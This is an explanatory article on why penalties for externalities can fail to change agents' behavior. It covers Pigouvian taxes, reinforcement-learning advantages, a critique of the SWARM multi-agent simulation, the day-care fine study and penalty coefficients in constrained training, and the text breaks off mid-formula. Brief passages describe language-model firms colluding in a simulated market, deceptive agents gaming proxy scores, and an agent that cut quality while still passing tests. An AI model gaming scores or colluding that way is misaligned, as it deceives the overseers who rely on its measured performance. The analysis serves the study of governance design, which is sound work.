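# Why penalizing agents for externalities can fail to change their harmful behavior

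## What a penalty must do to change an agent's behavior

An externality is an effect of one agent's action on others that is not included in that agent's own payoff. A factory that pours waste into a lake saves the cost of treating the waste, while the people who use the lake bear the damage. Externalities can also be beneficial, such as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate a neighbor's orchard, but economists and regulators worry mostly about the harmful ones.

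The idea goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that industrialists are interested in the private net product of their operations, not the social one, so self-interest directs resources well only where the two coincide. The usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which equals the marginal harm, meaning the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. The tax makes the polluter bear the full cost of its choice, which economists call "internalizing" the cost. The polluter then cuts back to the point where the benefit of another unit equals its full cost, including the harm to others.

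Governments also tax harmful activities to raise money. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI and tax policy, distinguishes corrective taxes from taxes that address a harm indirectly, by raising public money, without compelling anyone to internalize the cost. A tax can therefore succeed in raising revenue without changing the harmful behavior. Other penalties, including fines, negative rewards in AI training, and removal from a market or platform, can also leave the behavior unchanged.

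### Two factories on a lake

Suppose two factories share a lake, and each can treat its waste or dump it. Dumping saves a factory $2,000 a week and costs the other factory $3,000, because the other has to clean the water it draws. If both treat their waste, each earns $3,000 a week. If only one dumps, it earns $5,000 and the other earns $0. If both dump, each earns $3,000 + $2,000 − $3,000 = $2,000.

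Each factory gets 2 more from dumping than from treating, whatever its neighbor does, so game theorists call dumping the dominant choice. Both factories dump and end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had treated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of situations where each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off.

Suppose a lake authority charges 3 for dumping, which equals the harm it does to the neighbor. The table shows one factory's payoff under that charge and under two other charges that look similar.

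| This factory | Its neighbor | No charge | 3 for dumping | 1 for dumping | 3 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| treats | treats | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| dumps | treats | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| treats | dumps | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| dumps | dumps | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

With a charge of 3 for dumping, treating becomes dominant. A factory that treats its waste gets 3 instead of 2 next to a clean neighbor, and 0 instead of −1 next to a dirty one. Both factories therefore treat their waste, and the authority collects nothing. With a charge of 1, both keep dumping and the authority collects 2 a week. In the last column, the authority charges every factory 3 whether or not it dumps. It collects 6 a week, but dumping still comes out ahead by 2, as it did with no charge.

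### The penalty difference

To put this generally, take an agent that chooses between a harmful action H and a harmless action S. Write b(H) and b(S) for what each is worth to the agent before any charge, and P(H) and P(S) for the penalty it can expect after each. The agent prefers S when b(S) − P(S) is larger than b(H) − P(H), which rearranges to

P(H) − P(S) > b(H) − b(S).

An agent switches away from a harmful action only if the penalty for that action exceeds the penalty for the alternative by more than the agent's private gain from doing harm. The size of either penalty alone doesn't affect the choice.

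These are expected penalties, so the chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If inspectors catch a dumping factory half the time and fine it 3, the expected penalty is 1.5, so a factory that gains 2 by dumping still profits. If the same inspectors also wrongly fine a clean factory 3 one time in six, the clean factory expects to pay 0.5, and the difference between the two expected penalties falls to 1. A subsidy counts in the formula as a negative penalty, so paying 3 to every factory that treats its waste has the same effect on the choice as charging 3 for dumping, though the authority now pays.

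S has to be the agent's best alternative, which may not be the one the regulator had in mind. If a factory can dump its waste in the woods for free and save nearly as much, it will respond to a tax on lake dumping by dumping in the woods instead.

The derivation assumes an agent that weighs only expected payoffs. People who dislike risk respond more strongly to a rare, ruinous fine than its expected cost would predict, and a language model may not weigh payoffs consistently. The inequality is only a benchmark for such agents.

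A Pigouvian tax sets the penalty difference equal to the harm, so the agent stops exactly when the harm exceeds its private gain. If dumping had saved the factory 4 instead of 2, the factory would have paid the tax of 3 and kept dumping, and the two factories and the authority together would have been better off by 1 than if it had stopped. So harm can persist under a correct tax without the tax having failed. The failures to explain are cases where the harm exceeds the gain and the agent continues anyway.

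A charge set by hand should be based on the loss to others, not the net loss to the group. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) brought Pigou's idea into multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of several learning programs that act in one shared environment. It defines an externality as an effect on others that an agent's own reward leaves out, but measures it as total welfare under the best joint behavior minus total welfare when one agent departs from it. On the lake, that gives 6 − 5 = 1, because the dumper's saving of 2 offsets part of the neighbor's loss of 3, and a tax of 1 failed in the table. *LOPT* does not rely on this formula alone. It trains a central "tax planner" to find whatever taxes and allowances raise the sum of all agents' rewards.

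### Rewards, policies and advantages

A factory owner can read a tax schedule and respond to it, but many AI agents change their behavior only through training. For these agents, the condition a penalty must meet is slightly different.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action, given the state of the agent's surroundings, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. The reward is a number that scores the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat switches at random at first, but over many trials, training shifts its policy toward heating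 when the room is cold. For a language model, the state is typically a prompt and the action is the whole response.

Policy-gradient methods do this shifting directly. They sample actions from the current policy, score them, and adjust the network's parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Raw scores make this process noisy, so trainers first subtract a baseline, often the batch's average reward. The difference, called the advantage, is how much better an action scored than the baseline. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

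Suppose a learning agent runs a factory next to one that treats its waste, and the agent has tried dumping and treating its own waste once each. The rewards are 5 for dumping and 3 for treating, with an average of 4. The advantages, which are the rewards minus the average, are +1 and −1, so training makes dumping more likely. With a penalty of 3 for dumping alone, the rewards become 2 and 3 and the advantages −0.5 and +0.5, so training makes treating more likely. With a penalty of 3 for both options, the rewards become 2 and 0 and the average drops to 1. The advantages are +1 and −1 again, so training makes dumping more likely, just as it did without a penalty.

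Lambert explains that subtracting a baseline does not change the expected update as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. A penalty that is the same for every action is mathematically such a baseline. Because the probabilities of all actions must sum to one, training cannot make them all less likely.

With two actions the whole update fits on a line. Let p be the probability that the policy picks the harmful action, and let one adjustable parameter set p through the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve. The expected update to that parameter is then proportional to

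p × (1 − p) × (private gain − penalty difference).

The last factor restates the earlier condition that harm becomes rarer only if the penalty difference is larger than the gain. The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the agent tries both actions equally often and close to zero when it almost always takes the same one. At p = 0.99 the push is about 25 times weaker than at p = 0.5, because the agent so rarely tries the harmless action that there is little data for comparing the two. Even a large enough penalty can therefore take a very long time to change the behavior of an agent that almost always takes the harmful action.

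### Three places to put a penalty

A penalty for an AI agent can be a term in its training reward, a negative consequence in the environment where it acts, or a rule in its prompt.

One way a penalty can change an agent's behavior is through training, as with the tax planner of Hua and colleagues. The trainer subtracts the penalty from the reward, which changes the advantages and, through them, the policy. After training, the penalty is no longer needed as long as the agent meets situations like those it trained on, because its parameters already carry the effect.

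A fee, fine or suspension imposed on an agent while it works can change its behavior if the agent notices the penalty and reasons about it, or if someone retrains or replaces the agent based on its results. Otherwise, a charge only takes money from an account. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents with fixed behavior were penalized for the harm they caused. Total welfare fell from +262 to −67, while the measured harm stayed the same.

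A rule in the prompt, such as "do not collude with competitors", carries no penalty. Whether it works depends on how strongly earlier training has disposed the model to follow instructions when it would gain by breaking them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with enforced sanctions in a simulated market where two language-model firms repeatedly chose how much to produce and could profit by dividing the market between them. Each condition had 90 runs. With no governance, half of the runs ended in severe collusion, and a ban in the prompt brought no reliable improvement. A system that monitored market outcomes and imposed sanctions from a published schedule cut severe collusion to 5.6% of runs. These results show that forbidding an action is a different intervention from penalizing it, but they don't separate the effect of the sanctions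 from the effect of announcing them, because the published schedule also gave the agents new information.

### Conditions for success

A penalty that works has to meet five conditions.

1. The agent can adapt. It has a harmless option open to it, and its choice depends on what the options cost. A factory with no treatment plant, or a program that dumps on a fixed timetable, pays and carries on.
2. The penalty differs between the agent's options. Raising a flat charge from 3 to 300 does nothing for the lake, unless it drives the factories out of business.
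3. The difference exceeds the private gain, after allowing for the odds of detection and for fines that hit the innocent.
4. The charge falls on the agent that did the harm. When a group shares one penalty, each member pays mostly for what the others did. Difference rewards, which pay an agent the group's outcome minus what it would have been had that agent acted by a fixed default, are one attempt to restore the link.
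5. The learning signal reaches the policy. The agent has to sample both options during training, and the training method must not subtract the penalty back out on the way from reward to advantage.

Strictly, the second condition is a special case of the third, in which the difference is zero. It is listed separately because it needs a different fix. A charge that is too small should be raised, but if the charge is the same whether or not the agent acts harmfully, raising it only increases the agent's total penalty. The charge needs to depend on the harmful action instead.

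### Taxes in markets of AI agents

These conditions now matter in practice because researchers propose governing AI agents through prices. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes an emerging economic layer in which AI agents deal with one another, either sealed off from the human economy or open to it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, December 2025) argues that very general capabilities might first appear in such a network of narrower agents rather than in a single model. It proposes building safeguards into the market itself, including "taxes on externalities".

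The paper argues for a framework in which the market "must internalise negative externalities" and actions must incur direct costs if they use disproportionate computing power, pollute shared information or add to systemic risk. It says only that these costs "could function as a form of Pigouvian tax", and it does not test the tax.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a database that many agents search for background facts. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, so they suggest charging a fee for each submission, high for an entry that is 95% redundant and low for one that is new and verifiable. The agent therefore pays more for a duplicate than for a useful entry. Whether the difference is large enough to change its behavior depends on what it gains from writing duplicates, which the fee formula ignores. Even if the fee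 deters the agent, its best alternative may also be harmful, such as rewording a duplicate until its similarity score drops. The paper warns that capable groups of agents may find and exploit flaws in the incentives, and that estimating the true cost of complex actions may not yet be possible.

It also suggests micro-taxes on every interaction between agents, to discourage spam and rapid-fire probing. Such a tax can reduce the number of messages from agents whose alternative is to send nothing, because they pay only if they send. But an agent that is going to send a message anyway pays the same tax whether the message is harmful or harmless.

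## A simulation in which full charging left harm unchanged

Aiersilan and Savitt charged agents for harm in a simulation called SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems). The agents' behavior was fixed, so the charge lowered only their welfare. The simulation's equations are simple enough to work through by hand, and they show that the charge itself also has weaknesses, which would matter if the agents could learn.

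### From signals to a bill

At each step of a SWARM run, one agent (the initiator) proposes an interaction with another (the counterparty). An interaction is either beneficial or harmful, but nobody can observe which. SWARM estimates the probability of each from four signals, as a real platform would have to.

Each signal runs from −1 to 1. Task progress has a weight of 0.4. The other three have weights of 0.2 each: how often someone had to redo the work, how often a verifier rejected it or flagged a misused tool, and whether the counterparty became more or less engaged. The weighted sum is the proxy score v, which SWARM converts into p, the probability that the interaction is beneficial:

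p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v)).

Suppose an agent makes task progress of 0.8 with no rework and no rejections, and engagement stays the same. The score is 0.32 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.72, so p is 0.81. If the agent has to redo the work once, the rework signal drops from 1 to −0.4 and p falls to 0.71.

The interaction produces an expected surplus, which the two agents split equally, and an expected harm to others of (1 − p)h, where h is the size of the harm if it occurs. In the scenarios with h = 2, a beneficial interaction is worth 2 to the pair and a harmful one costs them 1, so the expected surplus is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. The payoffs are then

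- initiator: half the surplus − transfer − fees − rho × (1 − p)h + reputation bonus
- counterparty: half the surplus + transfer − fees − rho × (1 − p)h + reputation bonus

The transfer is a payment from the initiator to the counterparty, and the fees include taxes and fines. The parameter rho sets how much of the expected harm each agent pays for, from none at rho = 0 to all of it at rho = 1.

Each party to the p = 0.81 interaction gets 0.71 at rho = 0 and 0.33 at rho = 1, leaving aside transfers, fees and reputation. At p = 0.5, each gets 0.25 at rho = 0 and −0.75 at rho = 1. The charge is therefore larger for worse interactions, unlike the flat charge on the lake. An agent that cared about its payoff would have a reason to respond to it.

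### The same interactions at six prices

Aiersilan and Savitt ran the simulation at six values of rho, using the same five random seeds for each. They measured total welfare and toxicity, the average of 1 − p over accepted interactions. The last column of the table gives values on a straight line between the first and last welfare figures.

| Rho | Toxicity | Welfare | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
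| 0.0 | 0.3150 | 262.14 | 262.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.3150 | 229.18 | 229.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.3150 | 163.24 | 163.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.3150 | 97.32 | 97.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.3150 | 31.38 | 31.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.3150 | −67.51 | −67.51 |

Every welfare figure lies within about 0.01 of the line. The equations predict this if the agents carry out exactly the same interactions at every rho, because total harm is then fixed and welfare falls by 329.65 times rho. If the agents had become more careful as the charge rose, they would have caused less harm, and welfare would have fallen less steeply.

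The spread across seeds supports the same conclusion. If welfare falls along a straight line within each seed, the variance across seeds must be a quadratic function of rho. A quadratic fitted to three of the reported standard deviations reproduces the other three to two decimal places. So the sweep is one experiment with six different charges applied to it, and running more seeds would not have revealed an effect on toxicity.

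Aiersilan and Savitt diagnose the problem correctly when they write that their mostly rule-based agents treat taxes, freezes and audits "as mere accounting penalties rather than strategic constraints". An honest agent draws its task progress from a bell curve centered on 0.8, an opportunistic agent draws from a wider one centered on 0.4, and an adversarial agent produces negative progress. None of these rules uses rho. The opportunistic agent supposedly aims for the highest immediate payoff, but its script doesn't include the harm term even when rho has made that term part of its payoff.

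The fall in welfare is also less alarming than it looks, because both agents pay rho times the harm, so at rho = 1 the pair pays for the harm twice. The figures in the sweep fit this reading. With an average p of 0.685, the pair's combined charge at rho = 1 is 1.26 per interaction, which implies about 262 accepted interactions and a surplus of about 276, close to the 262.14 reported before any charge. If only one agent paid, the figures would require twice as many interactions and twice as much surplus.

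The harm to others is therefore about 165, half of the 329.65. Subtracting it once from the agents' uncharged welfare leaves about 97, the table's figure for rho = 0.5. The welfare measure omits the harm at rho = 0 and counts it twice at rho = 1. It also omits the revenue from the charge. If we count the harm once and treat the revenue as someone's income, as with the lake authority, total welfare is about 97 at every value of rho, so the charge only transferred money.

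SWARM's web page, *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, supports this reading because it describes rho of 0.5 or more as "full externality pricing". It also reports that populations with only 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than fully honest ones, and attributes this to a measurement artifact that disappears once rho reaches 0.5. A welfare measure that leaves out harm to others can make a harmful population look better.

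### Weaknesses that the fixed scripts hide

The equations imply several problems that would arise if learning agents replaced the scripted ones. Aiersilan and Savitt do not discuss these problems, which cannot affect toxicity in their sweep because none of their agents respond to the charge.

One is that even a perfect interaction incurs a charge. The proxy score cannot exceed 1, so p cannot exceed 0.88, and at rho = 1 each agent pays at least 0.24 per interaction. This would be fair if 12% of the interactions that look perfect were in fact harmful. But the 2 in the formula for p is a default setting, and the authors acknowledge that they did not calibrate the formula against human judgments. With a 5 in its place, p could reach 0.993 and the minimum charge would be about 0.01. The part of a charge that every interaction bears gives agents a reason to interact less, but no reason to interact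 better. (An appendix to the paper lists an average p of 0.098 for adversarial agents, although the default formula cannot produce a value below 0.119, so that table probably comes from a different calibration or contains an error.)

Charging both agents in full creates a different problem. An interaction does more good than harm when 3p − 1 is greater than 2(1 − p), or p > 0.6. Each agent breaks even at exactly p = 0.6 when rho = 0.5, but at p = 0.71 when rho = 1, so fully charged agents that could refuse would turn down worthwhile interactions with p between 0.6 and 0.71. The average interaction in the sweep, with p = 0.685, falls in that range.

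Lowering rho to 0.5 fixes this but weakens the incentive to be careful. An initiator whose sloppy work causes harm is then charged for only half of it, and the counterparty is charged for the rest. This gives the counterparty a reason to avoid sloppy partners, but no single value of rho gives agents the right incentives both to participate and to be careful.

The payoff equations also leave out most of what an agent might gain by doing harm. Since the surplus rises with p, both agents earn more from a better interaction even without a charge. The opportunistic agents are supposed to be saving effort, but the equations subtract nothing for effort. An agent can profit at its partner's expense only through the transfer, which the formulas do not link to p. SWARM therefore can't be used to work out how large a charge must be to outweigh a real temptation to do harm. One companion experiment does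 include such a temptation. In it, a simulated agent cut its costs by 98% over 579 interactions by lowering quality. It still passed every pass/fail test, although the measures based on p detected the decline.

Finally, the simulation charges agents for a low score, which is not quite the same as charging them for harm. SWARM's deceptive agents make almost no task progress but keep engagement high and rework low. If such an agent also avoids rejections and gets the maximum engagement score, its v is 0.6 and its p is 0.77. At rho = 1 its charge is 0.46 per interaction, only 0.08 more than that of the agent in the earlier example that did the work properly. A learning agent might find that it gets a higher payoff by appearing to do good work than by doing it.

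### Taxes, audits and freezes

Aiersilan and Savitt also varied other penalties one at a time. They evidently started from their "strict governance" scenario, because the results at the default settings match that scenario's.

| Change | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax from 0 to 30% | 0.294 to 0.313 | 136 to 72 |
| Chance of an audit from 0 to 50% | 0.299 to 0.300 | 112 to 107 |
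| Freeze threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 | 0.327 to 0.300 | 147 to 109 |
| Freeze threshold from 0.35 to 0.20 | 0.300 to 0.335 | 109 to 38 |

The transaction tax applies to the payment between two agents whether their interaction is good or bad, so it would give even agents that could adapt no reason to behave better. Unlike the charge for harm, it does not reduce welfare linearly. The first five percentage points lowered welfare by 15.1 and the step from 15% to 20% lowered it by 8.0, so the tax probably changed which interactions took place. In a companion experiment, a 15% tax reduced the number of interactions and lowered welfare from 165.1 to 140.0, with no improvement in toxicity. The paper doesn't explain how the tax makes scripted agents trade less.

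Audits are more targeted, since an agent pays only if an audit finds a violation. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that audits had little effect either because low audit rates already provided the maximum deterrence or because the fines were too small. The first explanation doesn't fit the data. If a few audits were enough to deter violations, toxicity should have dropped between no audits and a 5% chance of one, but it went from 0.2985 to 0.2986. Larger fines would not help as long as the scripts ignore fines.

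Suspending agents did reduce toxicity. SWARM's "circuit breaker" suspends an agent when its recent toxicity passes a threshold, and lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 cut toxicity by about 8% and welfare by 26%. Suspension doesn't require the agent to understand anything or change its behavior, because it removes the agent's interactions from the total, but it does have to target the right agents. At a threshold of 0.20, toxicity was higher than with the loosest setting, possibly because the breaker was also suspending honest agents. The well-behaved agent in the earlier example has a toxicity of 0.19, and redoing its work once raises that to 0.29, above that threshold.

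This result weakens one of the paper's main claims, that strict governance reduces welfare by over 40% without improving safety. The claim compares the strict scenario with an ungoverned baseline. Toxicity is 0.300 in both, while welfare is 181.38 in the baseline and 108.50 under strict governance. But the baseline has three honest agents, one opportunistic and one deceptive, and the strict scenario adds another opportunistic agent and an adversarial one. This raises the share of agents that are not honest from 40% to 57%, so strict governance might have worked by keeping toxicity from rising with that share.

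The payoffs differ as well. From the baseline to the strict scenario, the surplus from an interaction with p = 0.7 rises from 1.1 to 1.3, and the harm h rises from 2 to 3. The 40% gap therefore reflects differences in agents and payoffs as well as the effect of governance. A fair test would run the strict scenario's seven agents and payoffs without governance. The sweeps come closer to a fair test because they change only one lever, and in them the freeze threshold does affect safety.

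### Whether the charge or the filter did the work

The paper's most encouraging result comes from a companion experiment in Mesa, a general-purpose tool for simulating populations of agents. Aiersilan and Savitt combined the charge for harm with an adaptive acceptance threshold, which adjusts how good an interaction must be to go ahead. At rho = 1, this cut toxicity by 34% and raised welfare by 137% compared with a fixed threshold. They conclude that the welfare collapse in the main sweep was due to the lack of adaptation and is not inherent in charging for harm.

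That is probably right about the collapse, but it doesn't show that the charge reduced toxicity. Toxicity is an average over accepted interactions, so rejecting the worst ones lowers it automatically. If half of all proposals have p = 0.8 and half have p = 0.5, accepting everything gives a toxicity of 0.35. Rejecting the weaker half lowers it to 0.20, a drop of 43%, although no agent has improved.

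Welfare can rise for the same reason. With the baseline payoffs and rho = 1, an interaction with p = 0.8 gives the pair 0.6 and one with p = 0.5 gives them −1.5, so they are better off rejecting the weaker one. At rho = 0, the weaker interaction still gives them 0.5, so rejecting it would lower measured welfare. Part of the 137% gain may therefore come from avoiding a charge that the experimenters had set very high.

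The charge could still have contributed if the threshold depended on it. An agent that accepts any interaction with a positive payoff would accept interactions with p above 0.33 at rho = 0, but only those above 0.71 at rho = 1, so the charge would work by making the filter stricter. The paper doesn't specify how the threshold adapts.

Aiersilan and Savitt also mention runs in which learning agents, which improve their quality after a rejection, did better than non-adaptive ones at every level of rho. If those levels include rho = 0, as in the main sweep, at least some of the improvement needed no charge. Rejection is also a penalty, since the agent loses its share of the surplus, and it has the advantage of falling only on proposals below the threshold. Running the fixed and the adaptive threshold, each with and without the charge, would separate the two effects. The paper gives the 34% figure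 only for rho = 1.

### From scripted agents to learning ones

Some of SWARM's scripted agents do react to penalties. One type of adversary behaves well for a while after a freeze, to restore its score, and then goes back to causing harm. But the programmer chose this reaction in advance. SWARM's documentation likewise describes its basic agent types by set patterns of behavior, such as the deceptive agent that builds trust and then exploits it. Simulating such agents can show the effects of a response that someone has already thought of, but not which response a learning agent would discover or how large a charge would produce one.

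The paper's experiments with language models don't test whether the models respond to a higher rho. In one, characters running on Llama 3.1 8B made 305 proposals, eight times as many as the scripted agents, but earned nearly the same payoffs (0.544 against 0.551). In another, 54 episodes with two Claude models showed no statistically significant effect of adversarial prompts. Both are evidence that SWARM can score the behavior of language models. A third experiment comes closer. GPT-4o Mini rejected about 73 of 80 possible trades in a market with deceptive agents, and a model that can refuse bad trades might also refuse heavily penalized ones.

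The payoff equations suggest that a learning agent would respond to the charge. At rho = 1, lowering p by 0.1 reduces each agent's payoff by 0.35, of which 0.2 is added charges and 0.15 is lost surplus. Training on these payoffs would push the agent to raise p, either by doing honest work or by making its scores look better, unless cutting corners saved it more than 0.35. The flat toxicity in the main sweep doesn't measure how strong that push would be, so it isn't evidence against Pigouvian taxes in general.

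The sweep is more useful as a control. It shows that the charge has no mechanical effect on toxicity in SWARM, so if learning agents in the same setup became less toxic as rho rose, the improvement would have to come from changes in their behavior or choice of partners. The result may also hold for deployed agents that never see the charges and aren't retrained.

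## Penalties too small to outweigh the gain from harm

The charge did not change how SWARM's agents behaved because their scripts had no way to respond to it. An agent that weighs its payoffs can still choose to do harm if the charge is smaller than what it gains from the harm.

Suppose a harmful action is worth 3 more to an agent than its best alternative, and the penalty applies only to the harmful action. With a penalty of 1 or 2, the harmful action is still worth more than the alternative, so the agent keeps choosing it. With a penalty of 4, the harmful action is worth 1 less than the alternative, so the agent switches. An experimenter who tried only penalties of 0, 1 and 2 would see no change in behavior and might conclude that the agent doesn't respond to penalties at all.

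### Agents that choose with some randomness

Few real agents switch so sharply. A common model of a less consistent agent gives the probability of choosing harm as

1 / (1 + e^(−(gain − penalty)/T)),

where T, the "temperature", sets how random the choice is. Near T = 0 the agent almost always takes the better option, and at a high T it is close to tossing a coin. Trainers sometimes give a policy a bonus for staying random so that it keeps exploring, and with the usual bonus (T times the policy's entropy) the best policy has exactly these probabilities. The table shows how often an agent with a gain of 3 chooses harm.

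| Penalty | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 81.8% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 37.8% |

Every increase in the penalty now has some effect, but the effect of the first increases is small. At T = 0.5, a penalty of 1 changes fewer than 2% of decisions, which a small experiment would probably miss. The more random agent responds more to small penalties, but it still does harm more than a third of the time when the penalty exceeds the gain.

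A group of agents can respond gradually to a rising penalty even if each member switches abruptly. If a hundred factories have gains from polluting spread evenly between 2 and 4, a penalty of 1 stops none of them, a penalty of 3 stops half, and a penalty of 4 stops practically all. The elasticities that economists measure for environmental taxes are averages across many polluters, so they depend on how many polluters are close to the penalty at which they would stop.

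### Rare detection and limited funds

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, based a theory of law enforcement on the expected penalty, which is the fine times the chance of having to pay it. If an offender gains 3 and inspectors catch one offense in ten, the fine has to exceed 30 to deter the offense. Because catching offenders costs public money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, a government can save money by inspecting rarely and fining heavily.

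Raising fines only works if offenders can pay them. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed what he called the judgment-proof problem, in which someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it. An agent that owns 20 can't lose more than 20, so if inspectors catch one offense in ten, its expected penalty is at most 2, whether the official fine is 30 or 3,000. To deter a gain of 3, the inspectors would have to catch more than 15% of offenses. Once an agent owes everything it has, fines for further harm can't take anything more from it.

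Raising a fine above an AI agent's balance adds no deterrence if its operator can open a new account after a suspension. A regulator can require a deposit large enough to cover the fine, which also keeps out agents that couldn't have paid it. Penalties are also limited when a trainer clips a learning agent's rewards to a fixed range, a common way to keep training stable. If the lowest possible reward is −1, a penalty of 10 and a penalty of 1,000 have the same effect.

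### A small fine that increased lateness

In one well-known case, a small fine was followed by more of the behavior it was meant to discourage. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and if a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child. After counting late pick-ups for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly selected centers of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who arrived ten or more minutes late. They removed the fine 12 weeks later, without explanation. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per center per week.

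| Centers | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The 10-shekel fine was small. A baby-sitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, and parents rarely came after 4:30, so the fine bought up to half an hour of care at close to the market rate. But a fine that was merely too small should have left lateness unchanged or reduced it slightly. Lateness doubled, so the fine must have removed something else that had discouraged parents from being late.

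Gneezy and Rustichini suggest two unwritten penalties for lateness that the fine may have removed. The contract with parents didn't mention lateness, so parents may have feared that coming late too often would have serious consequences, such as losing their child's place. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. Alternatively, parents may have felt guilty about taking advantage of a teacher's kindness, and the fine turned that kindness into a service they could buy. On either account, the fine replaced an unwritten penalty with a weaker one of 10 shekels.

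The researchers acknowledge that their data can't show which explanation is right. The first more easily explains what happened after the fine ended, since parents who had learned that the center was lenient had no reason to forget it. The second also has to assume that people keep treating something as a commodity once it has had a price. Another of their experiments gives the second explanation some support. In it, people paid 0.10 shekels for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people paid nothing per answer.

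Neither explanation implies that all fines backfire, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. An agent trained only on a numerical reward has no guilt or unwritten contract to lose, so a small penalty is more likely to leave its behavior unchanged than to make it worse.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (2005), in *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'*, doubted the result. In passages that the economics website Econlib reprinted, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he couldn't get permission to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, then reported a follow-up that used some of his suggestions, and the managers agreed to take his calls. The study covered ten centers for 18 weeks and introduced the same fine in six of them. Lateness rose again in those six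 centers, and it rose further after the fine ended. The increase was larger among families who had been late more often before.

Online survey respondents who read a version of the day-care case reacted in the opposite way, expecting to be late less often with a fine and returning to their original answers once it was removed. People may not predict their own behavior well, so this is weak evidence against the field results. But those results come from two studies by the same pair of researchers, and the backfire effect is less certain than its fame suggests.

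### From too little effect to too much

Raising a penalty that is too small works if the goal is to stop the harmful behavior altogether, but it can fail if the goal is to keep harm below a limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) demonstrate this in *Position* with an example from trigonometry. Their paper is about training neural networks, but the example can also describe an agent that harms others.

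The agent chooses a number x between 0 and π/2. Its private cost is cos x, which falls from 1 to 0 as x rises, and the harm to others is sin x, which rises from 0 to 1. Left alone, the agent chooses π/2 and causes the maximum harm. A regulator who wants the lowest private cost with harm of at most 0.5 would choose x = π/6, where the private cost is 0.87.

Now suppose the regulator sets no limit but charges c per unit of harm, so that the agent minimizes

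cos x + c sin x.

The second derivative, −cos x − c sin x, is negative throughout, so the total is lowest at one of the two ends. It is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the agent stays at π/2 and causes as much harm as before; if c is above 1, it moves to 0 and causes none. The two ends tie when c is exactly 1, and no value of c makes the agent choose π/6.

The textbook choice for c is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the private cost rises as the limit tightens. In this example, c is 0.58, which makes the desired answer, x = π/6, the worst possible choice. The total cost is 1.15 there, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.58 at x = π/2.

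A graph of harm against private cost shows why. The agent's options form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. For any given c, all points with the same total lie on a straight line, and minimizing the total means sliding that line toward the origin until it is about to lose contact with the curve. Because the curve bulges away from the origin, the last point of contact is always an end. In general, a fixed coefficient can reach only the points on the curve's convex envelope, the path of a string pulled taut around the side of the curve facing the origin. Here the string would touch the quarter circle only at its two ends, so no fixed coefficient can reach the options between them.

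The first reductions in harm cost far more than the later ones. Cutting harm from 1 to 0.9 adds 0.44 to the private cost, while cutting it from 0.1 to 0 adds only 0.005. A charge that makes the first cuts worthwhile therefore makes the rest worthwhile too. A factory faces costs like these if it has to build a treatment plant before it can treat its first gallon of waste.

The jump is a failure only if the regulator needs to meet a specific limit. If c is the true harm per unit, cos x + c sin x is the total cost to everyone, so the extreme that the agent chooses is also the best outcome for the group. A Pigouvian tax would then work as intended.

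Ramirez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small classifier trained on 400 data points. They wanted its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. Raising the penalty coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.46, a 4,600-fold increase, moved that average only from 49.96% to 51.08%. A coefficient of 1 raised the average to 54%, and 2.15 overshot the target, raising it to 75%. At 4.6 the average reached 89%, by which point accuracy had dropped from 99.75% to about 50%.

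Some networks respond more gradually. In a test on handwritten digits, the goal was a network with half of its connections active. The active share fell from 84.5% at a penalty coefficient of 0.001 to 68.1% at 0.03 and 25.3% at 1. It still took seven full training runs to find a coefficient that brought the share within a percentage point of 50%.

### Raising the charge until the limit holds

Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the limit explicitly and letting the coefficient adjust during training. In the simplest version, known as the Lagrangian approach, the trainer updates the coefficient after each step:

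new coefficient = old coefficient + step size × (harm − limit),

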